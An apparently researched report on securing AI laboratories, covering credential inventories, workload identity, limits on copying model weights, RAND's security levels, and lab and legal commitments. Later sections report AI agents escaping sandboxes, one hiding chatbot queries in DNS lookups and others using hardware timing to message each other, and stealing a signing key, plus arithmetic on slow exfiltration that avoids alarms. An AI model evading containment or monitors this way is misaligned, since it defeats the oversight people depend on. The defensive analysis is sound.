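In 2025, the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of common security flaws, listed the ten main risks of non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys. The top risk is failing to remove identities after a person or project has gone, followed by leaked secrets. As Skverer explains in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), experts from five security companies ranked each risk by how easily an attacker could exploit it, how much damage it could do, how common it is and how hard it is to spot. They used both data on real breaches and their own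 experience, so the order is partly expert judgement. At least one of the five companies, Astrix Security, sells a product for managing such identities.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more exact rules for tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) drafted them in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, with help from CISA and the National Security Agency. The rules are for federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them, so most AI laboratories can treat the rules as advice. NIST invited comments on several of the draft's time limits and published the final version on 15 September 2026, according to its *News & Updates*.

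Good measurements are scarce. Most published figures show how often companies neglect a practice, not how many break-ins the practice prevents.

### An inventory with owners and end dates

An account that isn't in any inventory can remain open for years after it is no longer needed. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an inventory of cryptographic keys that records each key's type and purpose, where the organisation will use and store it, and how long it should last. A laboratory can record the same details for passwords, tokens and service accounts.

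These details are easiest to collect when somebody creates the credential. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to require registration for every token used in AI work and to investigate any credential of unknown origin. Collecting the details later is harder. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported from another survey that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running on their systems. Token Security, a vendor that benefits from a high figure, commissioned that survey. But organisations can only report agents they have since discovered, so the true share could also be higher.

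Each entry needs an owner, because a reviewer who finds an old key must ask someone whether a program still depends on it. Vachon recommends one developer and one purpose per test account, with an alert when no authorized user remains. The Cloud Security Alliance prefers team ownership and suggests deciding in advance who can cancel the credential. The two recommendations are compatible, since a team remains when one of its members changes jobs.

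When people share a credential, nobody can tell from the logs who did what, and the company can't cut off one person without cutting off everyone. GitLab used a shared API key for one of the tools that manage its sandbox accounts until March 2026, when it gave each user a separate key.

An end date on a credential protects the company if the owner forgets to revoke it. Vachon suggests that test accounts expire periodically and be easy to renew, and the Cloud Security Alliance adds that the owner should have to justify each renewal. Renewals also need a maximum length, to prevent extensions like the thirty years that Microsoft's researchers added to a storage link.

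GitLab applies a similar idea to test machines. Every Friday night, after a day's notice, it switches off the Google Cloud machines in employees' individual sandboxes. Employees can exempt a machine by adding a label, or turn it back on when they resume work. A machine left over from a demonstration stays off, which saves money and gives intruders less to attack. GitLab puts the immediate saving at more than 28%, which corresponds to two days out of seven.

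GitLab saved about $2,300 a year per account by removing departed employees' test accounts. Few other clean-ups of test accounts have a measured result. The saving is a good financial reason to inventory such accounts, but GitLab did not report how many of them an intruder could have used to reach anything valuable.

### Logins that resist phishing

Many companies protect logins with a password and a six-digit code from a phone. IBM's *What is credential management?* points out that a stolen code is of little use because it expires almost immediately. But a criminal can build a fake login page that passes the password and code to the real site within seconds, while the code still works.

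A hardware security key prevents phishing. It contains a secret that never leaves the device. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret to sign the challenge together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. A fake site can collect only a signature for its own address, which the real site will reject, so the key protects employees even if they don't notice that the page is fake.

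NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a login at the highest assurance level to resist phishing, use two distinct authentication factors and rely on a key that nobody can export from the device. Passkeys that sync between a person's phone and laptop also resist phishing if companies implement them correctly, and they make it simpler to recover from a lost device (NIST, 2024). However, syncing copies the key, so these passkeys do not meet the rule against export. A laboratory might reasonably accept them from a contractor who grades answers but require hardware keys for anyone who can change permissions.

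The argument for such logins rests on how they work, and they protect only against attacks on the login itself. They would not have stopped the contractor's worker who reportedly gave friends access to Mythos, and they do not stop a thief who copies a session token after an employee has logged in. Older login methods can also undo the protection. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article from Astrix, notes that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace still support app passwords, which bypass multi-factor authentication. A company that hands out security keys therefore has to switch off app passwords too.

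### Separate test systems and narrow permissions

Separate tenants for test and production should limit an intruder who takes over a test system to test material. This separation failed at Microsoft because a test application had permissions in the corporate tenant. OWASP therefore advises companies to give each environment its own identities and access rules, according to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10*. Galluzzo and Regenscheid apply the same principle to the keys that sign tokens, so a key generated for one part of a company's systems must not work in another.

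Data, as well as permissions, can cross from production into test systems. If an engineer copies real customer conversations to a test machine, that machine needs production-level protection. GitLab bars its most sensitive class of data from shared sandbox accounts, but someone still has to check what employees upload.

Within each environment, a narrow token limits which service will accept it, what data it opens and what its holder can do with that data. A token for reading one folder of test questions should not let a thief delete the questions or read other folders. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require a token to identify its issuer, the user or program it represents, the service that should accept it and the period in which it is valid. A login for OpenAI's help forum could also open employees' ChatGPT accounts, which shows why it matters to name the service.

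Over-privileged identities caused 37% of security incidents involving non-human identities, according to a Cloud Security Alliance report cited by The Hacker News. This suggests that excess permissions are worth fixing, although an incident can have several causes, and narrower permissions might have reduced the damage without preventing the break-in. Resilient Cyber cites an analysis of hundreds of thousands of cloud identities that found 99% of them too permissive, a share too high to help much in deciding which to fix first.

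Narrowing permissions is slow because engineers often don't know in advance what a program will need. They can start from what it has used. Suppose a service account has 40 permissions and the logs show that it used six of them in the past 90 days. One of the other 34 may be for a yearly backup, and if engineers remove it, nobody will notice the mistake until the backup fails. They can reduce this risk by asking the account's owner first and by disabling permissions before deleting them.

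### When a contract ends

OWASP's top risk applies to people as well as programs. The Hacker News reports that over 50% of organisations have no formal process for retiring non-human identities, but does not name a source for the figure.

GitLab automatically removes an employee's sandbox accounts when the employee leaves. This method depends on the company's staff directory, which doesn't normally record when somebody leaves a supplier. For contractors, a laboratory can give each account the same end date as the contract, require the supplier to report departures, and ask it every few weeks to confirm the list of names. The regular check catches departures the supplier forgot to report.

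The supplier's programs need the same treatment, because they may hold tokens for the laboratory's storage or chat. Vachon recommends a kill switch for employees' access to online services, since someone who has just lost a job could empty an account before anybody notices. A laboratory also needs a kill switch for each supplier, so that it can cut off every connection within minutes of a breach. It can act that quickly only if the inventory lists those connections.

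### Scanning for leaked secrets

Scanning software searches code, logs and messages for strings that look like credentials. It is best to scan code before an employee uploads it, because the employee can then remove any credentials while nobody else has them. Scans after publication also have to cover old versions of the code, as Wiz's survey of AI companies did.

Finding a leaked secret achieves little unless someone revokes it. GitGuardian's 2026 report counted nearly 29 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*. Of the secrets exposed as far back as 2022, 64% still worked in early 2026. Both companies sell security products, but it is easy to test whether a key works. The 64% figure suggests that many owners either never hear about the leak or don't act on it.

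Some owners may hesitate to cancel an exposed credential because they don't know what will break. In the Cloud Security Alliance's February survey, 30% of organisations took more than a day just to assess a serious credential leak. The alliance advises companies to authorise automatic cancellation in advance for when the evidence of exposure is strong, and to rehearse it. A good inventory makes cancellation less frightening, because the responder can look up which programs use the key and warn their owners.

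### Replacing a stored key with workload identity

A laboratory can remove many stored keys altogether. Suppose a program scores a model every night and has to read a folder of test questions. The traditional method is to save a storage key in the program's settings, where it works until somebody cancels it. With workload identity, the program instead proves what it is each time it runs:

1. An engineer writes a rule on the laboratory's token server. The nightly scoring job, when it runs on the evaluation machines, may read the folder of test questions.
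2. The job starts, and the platform that runs it gives it a signed statement identifying the job and the machine. The job can't forge this statement because only the platform has the signing key.
3. The job sends the statement to the token server, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the statement is meant for this server. It then looks up the rule.
4. The token server gives the job a token that is valid for 15 minutes and only for reading that folder.
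5. The storage service checks the token whenever the job asks for a file. It rejects any request to change a file or open another folder.
6. If the job needs more time, it asks for a new token before the old one expires. Once the job has finished, it stops asking, and its last token expires within 15 minutes.

The engineers no longer have a storage key to paste into code or forget to cancel. Unmitigated Risk's *Automating Non-Human Identities* compares credentials tied to both the machine and the program to multi-factor authentication for devices. A thief who copies the program to another computer can't get a token, because the platform won't confirm that computer's identity. OWASP recommends a version of this for automated build and release systems, which often have broad permissions. The rule from step 1 still needs an owner and an end date, because it will keep working after everyone has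 forgotten the project.

A thief who copies a 15-minute token at a random moment has on average seven and a half minutes to use it. With a key that the laboratory replaced once a year, the thief would have six months on average. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft recommends that tokens generally last no more than an hour, and less for more sensitive data. This limit is a judgement, and they concede that a single threshold is "very challenging to pin down".

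Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief with a credential that lasts 15 minutes could copy about 1.1 terabytes, more than half of a two-terabyte set of weights. Short credential lifetimes therefore can't replace narrow permissions or a limit on outgoing data.

Workload identity also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the running job. The intruder can request a new token every 15 minutes, and the server will issue it because the platform correctly identifies the request as coming from the right job on the right machine. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise considering the context as well, rather than relying on a valid token alone. For example, if the scoring job normally reads 200 files a night and then requests 50,000, the storage service could block the request and alert somebody. Workload identity does make clean-up easier. When responders shut the job down, its last token soon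 expires, whereas a thief with copies of stored keys can use each one until the company has found and replaced it.

This system makes the keys that sign tokens more valuable, because anyone who steals one can forge tokens for any job. For systems of moderate or higher sensitivity, the draft requires agencies to keep signing keys in protected hardware. It also recommends replacing them at least every 30 days in a cloud service whose customers share keys, every three months if each customer has its own, and every year on an organisation's own premises. Agents at OpenAI used a signing key six days after other agents stole it, so none of these schedules would have stopped them. Protected hardware would have made the key much harder to copy, although an intruder in control of the server could still have used the hardware to sign tokens.

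An AI agent may do something its owner did not intend. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists separate identities for agents, narrowly scoped credentials, and monitoring that lets people undo an agent's actions among the most common requests from organisations that wrote to NIST. The filings are opinions, but the July attacks support the request for narrow credentials. CISA, the National Security Agency and allied agencies published joint guidance on AI agents in spring 2026. According to Token Security's *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies noted that existing lists of AI security risks were not written for agents that plan tasks and change files on their own.

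### A six-week evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory asks an outside company to test an unreleased model, codenamed Heron, for six weeks. Four of the company's employees will write questions and study Heron's answers, and a program will run longer tests overnight. The weights stay on the laboratory's servers.

Priya, an engineer at the laboratory, owns the project. Before it starts, she sets up a separate tenant with no permissions in the research or production tenants. She enters five accounts in the inventory, one for each evaluator and one for the program, and gives all of them an end date of day 42. The evaluators receive hardware security keys.

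| Account | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four evaluators | Query Heron up to a daily limit; read and write the project's results | Other unreleased models; weights, training data, internal code and chat |
| Overnight test program | Get 15-minute tokens to query Heron; add results | Reading the evaluators' notes; creating accounts or keys |
| Priya | Add and remove permissions with a colleague's approval | Reading the evaluators' test questions; changing the logs |

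Priya tests the access restrictions before handing over the accounts. She logs in as an evaluator, requests another unreleased model and tries to open another project's files. If either attempt succeeds, the evaluation doesn't start until somebody fixes the problem.

On day 17 one of the evaluators resigns. The contract requires the company to report this within a day, but the company forgets. On day 21 Priya sends the company her list of names to confirm, learns of the departure and disables the account that afternoon. The former employee could have used Heron for four days, and without the regular check could have used it for 25.

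On day 24 the evaluators make three requests. The first is to test a version of Heron that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, to learn what a determined criminal could get from it. A colleague approves this, and Priya adds the permission for two people for five days. She refuses the second request, a shared API key for the whole team, because the logs would not show who had used it. She also refuses the third, a copy of the weights, because the tests need only Heron's answers.

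The laboratory logs every login, token, refused request and permission change, and records who queried which version of the model and when. It keeps these logs outside the project's tenant so that an intruder there can't erase them. It stores them for a year because a company may not discover misuse until months later. It leaves the test questions out of the logs because it might otherwise accidentally train a later model on them.

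The evaluators also give the laboratory a schedule of their tests, the kind of context Vachon recommends because it makes alerts easier to judge. Thousands of requests at 3 a.m. on day 12 are normal if the schedule includes an overnight test, but the same burst on day 39, when no test is scheduled, is a reason to call the company.

All the accounts stop working at the end of day 42. The next morning Tom, a colleague who granted none of the permissions, checks that nothing remains:

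- He lists every account and application that can query Heron and compares the list with the inventory. Starting from the model lets him find permissions that somebody granted in another tenant.
- He searches the logs for keys, accounts and applications that anyone created during the project, and confirms that each one is gone.
- He asks an evaluator to try logging in, and tries to get a token for the overnight program himself. Both attempts should fail.
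- He obtains the company's written confirmation that it has deleted its copies of Heron's answers. The laboratory can't verify this.
- He deletes the tenant and sets a reminder to check it again after the grace period.

The reminder matters because cloud accounts may be recoverable after deletion. At GitLab, staff can restore a deleted Amazon account for 90 days and a Google project for 30. If Tom's tenant has a 90-day grace period, someone could restore it until day 133. The laboratory can also leave an alert on the old credentials. An attempt to use one on day 60 would mean that either a forgotten program is still running or somebody has stolen the credential.

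### What the controls cost

In the Cloud Security Alliance's February survey, 29% of organisations spent more than 24 hours a month managing and reviewing non-human identities. Three working days is not much for a large company, but the figure excludes the time people spend waiting for approval. Suppose 300 researchers each make two access requests a week and wait 15 minutes for each. Together they lose 150 hours a week, nearly the work of four full-time employees. If the approver has gone home, the wait can last until morning.

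Short-lived tokens can also break long jobs. A training run that lasts 30 days and renews its token every hour needs 720 renewals. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the run has about a 7% chance of at least one failure. With 100 machines renewing separately, a failure somewhere is almost certain. If the run then stops at night and 1,000 chips stand idle for eight hours at $3 an hour, the laboratory loses $24,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

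Jobs can reduce this risk by renewing early and retrying after a failure. But retries don't help if the token server is down for longer than the token's remaining life, because every job then loses access at once. Unmitigated Risk warns that failing to issue new credentials can cause outages and recommends a separate issuer in each part of the system that could fail on its own. Extra issuers cost money and need protection too.

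Companies keep powerful emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts, so that administrators can still get in when the normal login system fails. Deleting these accounts could turn a small outage into a long one. GitLab reserves the most powerful account in each Amazon sandbox for security incidents and related administration, and does not give it to ordinary staff. Emergency accounts are attractive to thieves because they can bypass most other controls. A company can store their credentials offline, alert several people whenever anyone uses one, and replace the credential afterwards.

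The hardest harm to measure comes from people who work around strict rules. A developer who can't get a test account quickly may borrow a colleague's password. OWASP's list includes developers who run commands through service accounts and teams that use one service account for several programs. Resilient Cyber suggests that teams reuse accounts this way because permissions are hard to tailor. Both practices can leave a laboratory less secure than it would be with a looser rule that people followed, because the logs record the wrong user and one stolen credential gives access to more systems.

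Making the approved method quick is probably the best remedy, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. GitLab's self-service sandboxes give employees less reason to set up private ones that the company doesn't know about. A laboratory can likewise quickly approve sandboxes that contain only public data and can't connect to other systems, and reserve slower approvals for accounts that could lead to an unreleased model or its weights.

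## Barriers around the weights and how far they can be checked

Even with short-lived tokens and quick revocation, a stolen credential will sometimes work. RAND advises laboratories that want to stop insiders and criminal syndicates to assume that an attacker already has unauthorized access. The barriers around the weights therefore have to hold even against someone with a valid login.

### Fewer copies and a second signature

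To protect its model weights, a laboratory needs to know where every copy is. RAND recommends gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. Laboratories haven't always done this. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, a co-author of a later security standard says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. OpenAI kept some copies in research locations until after the July attacks.

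Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. It adds little protection if the same login gives access to both the file and the key, so the laboratory needs to keep the keys in a separate service that very few accounts can use.

With two-person approval, one stolen login isn't enough to copy a model's weights. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a finished model to a new group of machines. The storage system holds the request until a colleague from another team approves it, and it logs both names. A thief with the engineer's login must also steal the colleague's login or persuade the colleague to approve the request. Persuasion is easier if the colleague approves 50 requests a day and has stopped reading them, so this control works best when such requests are rare.

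Programs are harder to control this way. A server that answers customers' questions has to load the weights whenever it restarts, and nobody approves each restart. The laboratory can require two people to approve any change to the server's program or permissions, but an intruder who takes over the running server may not need to change either.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, and they disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

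### Using a model without being able to copy it

Researchers can often do their work, such as querying a model, fine-tuning it or measuring how it behaves, without having the model's files. A hardened interface allows only these tasks. A program on the machines that hold the weights accepts a short list of commands, none of which returns the weight files, then runs them and sends back the results.

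RAND wants the program behind such an interface to be simple and to use as little outside code as possible, since any of it may contain a flaw. A laboratory will face pressure to add commands. A researcher studying a model's inner workings may want to read thousands of its internal numbers at a time, but a command that returns any weight on request would let a thief copy the model piece by piece.

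Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk and on their way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator of that computer, or a thief with the administrator's login, might then read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with special chips:

1. The server starts, and its chip computes a fingerprint of the software that is running.
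2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The laboratory's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the key service sends the decryption key to a protected part of the server's memory.
5. The server decrypts the weights there. The chip prevents other programs on the machine, including the administrator's, from reading them.

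If an intruder changes the software so that it writes the weights to a file, the software's fingerprint changes and the key service does not send the key. The method can still fail if the approved software has a flaw or the intruder gets a new version approved. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for everyday use with models.

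### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit slows the theft of weights because the files are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and about 9.3 days at ten megabits a second.

| Speed | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
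| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

The limit gives defenders time to react. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that when a monitoring system flags one of the company's own AI agents, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes and should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30. If a laboratory responded to a thief at that speed, the thief would have an hour, enough to copy 450 gigabytes, nearly half of the model, at one gigabit a second, but only 4.5 gigabytes at ten megabits a second.

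A patient thief can try to avoid the alert. Midnight Blizzard was inside Microsoft for about six weeks before anyone noticed. To copy one terabyte in 42 days, a thief needs to take about 24 gigabytes a day, or 2.2 megabits a second. An alarm that looks for sudden large transfers could easily miss this. The laboratory would have to add up everything that leaves the weight store over several months and investigate why the total keeps growing. Slow copying also has drawbacks for the thief, because each extra day is another chance to get caught and a model loses value as newer ones appear. At 0.1 megabits a second, copying the terabyte would take two and a half years.

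A thief can get around download limits on individual accounts by splitting the copy among several. If each account may download two gigabytes a day, a thief with 20 accounts can take 40 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte in 25 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the place where the weights are stored, whichever accounts request it. RAND also recommends that strongly protected systems enforce the limit in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

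Quantising the weights, as Mistral did with the version of its model that leaked as Miqu, would reduce the time a thief needs to copy them. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the copying time at any transfer speed, but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A thief who did this and also used the 20 accounts would need less than two weeks.

The cap must also leave enough bandwidth for the model's real users. Suppose a service sends 25,000 people 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes a token. Their answers need 40 megabits a second, and a thief using all of that could copy a terabyte in 2.3 days. If the laboratory spreads the users over 100 servers and limits each server to its share, 0.4 megabits a second, a thief who controls only one server needs more than seven months. A thief who controls all 100 could still finish in 2.3 days, but users would notice that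 their answers had stopped.

Some of RAND's experts called output limits an incredibly useful tool that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends largely on the system. A store that only keeps finished models can manage with a very low limit, but a research cluster that moves checkpoints between buildings all day can't. Network limits also can't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so RAND recommends searching the premises for unauthorised devices as well.

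### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report groups these controls with many others into five security levels. RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and each level includes all the controls in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security that any technology company can easily get |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on a few monitored systems; multi-factor authentication |
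| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

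SL3 is the lowest level that addresses the kind of theft credential sprawl makes possible, because SL2 does not cover insiders and a thief with an employee's credential can do much of what the employee could. SL3 also requires suppliers to be as secure as the laboratory itself, so a laboratory that let a poorly protected contractor handle its weights would not meet SL3.

RAND's definitions require less certainty of protection against stronger attackers. A system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

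The levels are based more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously slow down the most capable states. A company's level is also a poor measure of its exposure to weaknesses that bypass its controls, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a laptop, which even eight layers of security around the main store wouldn't protect.

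RAND has extended this work without revising the levels for weights. The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapts those levels to research ideas, with separate "insight security levels" and 44 methods of attack. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that each person sees only the projects they need.

Other researchers have begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. According to a fuller summary by Thiergart and colleagues, it concentrates on work that laboratories must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a related project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers.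 These efforts set a target but are not evidence that any laboratory has reached it. The speaker in *Security* notes that laboratories' actual levels are not publicly stated.

### What the laboratories promise

Most leading AI companies have a policy of using stronger security for more dangerous models. They test a model for certain abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and add protection if the results cross a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

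OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), has the most specific list of protections. The company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, logs access in detail and requires multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. Interfaces to the weights are rate-limited and open only to authorised staff. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default".

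The framework does not give the numbers an outsider would need to judge these measures. A rate limit of ten gigabits a second would fit the description as well as one of ten megabits, but it would let a thief copy the weights in minutes rather than days. OpenAI also does not say how many people can approve access or which of RAND's levels it aims for. Confidential computing is not on the list, but OpenAI calls the list incomplete, so the company may still use it.

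OpenAI's promise to restrict egress may also guarantee little, even if the company keeps it. The sandbox that agents escaped from in July, less than two months after OpenAI published the promise, did restrict egress.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protection, called AI Safety Level 3, for its most capable models. It listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and a cap on the data that can leave the systems holding them. Because the weights are large, Anthropic hoped to set the cap low enough to catch an intruder before they finished copying them. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the controls, so the list is better evidence of what it had built by 2025 than of what it promises now.

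The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred directly to RAND's scale. It recommended security at roughly SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. This target is clearer than OpenAI's, but outsiders still can't tell from it whether Google has reached the recommended level.

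These promises give more attention to test systems than to contractors' systems. OpenAI's posts since July deal mainly with the systems where it trains and tests models. Its framework includes screening and training contractors, but its list of measures does not mention the systems their employers run. Those systems may never hold weights. If so, a thief who gets into one can at most use a model, as reportedly happened with Mythos. A laboratory could easily clarify this by stating that it never allows weights on a supplier's machines.

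### OpenAI's offline training environment

OpenAI listed egress controls among its defences in a December 2025 post on cyber resilience. In August, after the July attacks, it reported that it had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges (permissions that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them), and redesigned its networks so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. A significant number of jobs involving its new model Astra were still on hold because they had not moved to the new systems.

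Another escape followed on 20 September. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), a model was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it found that a misconfigured DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites, would pass its queries to the internet. The model hid questions to a public chatbot in these queries. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, but an automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

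Two and a half hours is enough to copy a terabyte of weights over a connection of one gigabit a second. DNS is much slower. At 1,000 lookups a second, each carrying 150 bytes of data, about 1.35 gigabytes would get out in that time, and the whole terabyte would take 77 days. There is no report that this model tried to take any weights, but the case does show that a working alarm is of limited use if the mechanism meant to stop the activity fails.

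OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" in which models now train and take most of their tests. Models still learn to browse, using saved copies of web pages. To look for weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of its strongest hacking models attack the system. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens. The attacking models escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on, and found a way to message each other by manipulating the timing of shared hardware.

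The environment is not completely offline, because OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The red-team agents found flaws in almost all of these services and used them to gain limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company says it has patched the flaws and tightened the network. Keeping authentication connected is a problem because the system that checks credentials is very useful to an intruder, but it is also hard to disconnect.

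OpenAI's own summary is more reassuring. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out other routes, and the reassurance depends on the monitors and on somebody responding to them in time.

In a post on 2 November, OpenAI announced the "security sprint" for which it had hired Cathedral. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three layers around a model in training: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network boundary that cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. OpenAI writes that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and that it now also monitors all internal uses of its frontier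 models that involve tools.

OpenAI designed these changes to contain its models, but some of them would also hinder a human thief. A thief also has to move the weights out over a network, and a cluster without internet access has fewer ways out. The protection is weaker against somebody with an administrator's login, who may be able to open a connection that an AI agent in a sandbox can't. Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie.

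### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with rules in Europe and California. These rules require companies to explain how they protect weights, but mostly let them choose the protections.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security chapter, signatories should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not working for a state, and put suitable measures in place. OpenAI's list of measures follows the code's headings, which include the protection of unreleased weights, hardened interfaces and insider threats. Under the code, signatories should also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, generally within five days.

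California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by anyone inside or outside the company. They may leave out details to protect their security, but they must follow what they publish. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so secret copying by a spy might never qualify.

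New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

A company with weak security can comply with the Californian law if it describes that security honestly. The law still has some value because it makes a false description a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. In Europe, the AI Office may learn of a theft, but the code doesn't require the company to tell the public.

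### The dispute over OpenAI's internal security

In early November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters report on OpenAI's security, citing five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had complained for years to top leaders and the board that outsiders and foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to OpenAI's monorepo could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, and the company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

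Three of the people also criticised the sandboxes where researchers test new models, saying that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed these and other internal tools for security. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for new security flaws.

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' sources also said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

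The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the sources mostly describe years of past practice and who could read code and documents, while OpenAI mostly describes the present and where it keeps its weights. It is quite possible that staff could read far too much while the weights were kept somewhere safer. OpenAI says it "now" conducts regular reviews, which comes close to conceding that it once did not. The company has also acted as if the problem were serious. One source told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of the work, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

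Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, offered an explanation under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Unnamed former colleagues may have grievances, and DePue describes a motive, not a particular flaw. But his account fits a problem RAND's experts also saw, since they argued most about the controls that would slow researchers down.

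The report followed an arrest that made insiders look like a more immediate threat. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find company documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet ruled on the charges. Such an employee would not need to steal a credential, and a tool that searches all of a company's documents makes broad access much more useful to someone who misuses it.

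### What outsiders have confirmed

Few of these claims have had a public check by anyone independent of the people making them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with code access could see many unrelated projects | Reuters' sources | Hacktron got into the main repository through one employee's account, but did not measure how much it could read |
| The weights are not in that repository | OpenAI | No published check, though GitHub's limit on file size makes the claim plausible |
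| OpenAI did not regularly review its research sandboxes | Three of Reuters' sources | Agents escaped from one in July, which proves a flaw but not a lack of reviews |
| Reviews are now regular | OpenAI | No published check |
| Frontier training has no live internet access | OpenAI | Outside evaluators warn that they have not verified all the fixes, according to Diario TI |

Outside auditors check OpenAI's security for its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II reports, which companies commonly use to reassure customers. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor takes samples over a period of months and checks whether the company's controls worked as described. If the company says that two people approve each request, the auditor might pick 25 requests and look for both names. This would catch a company that had invented its controls, but it would probably not reveal whether a skilled attacker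 could get the weights without making a request.

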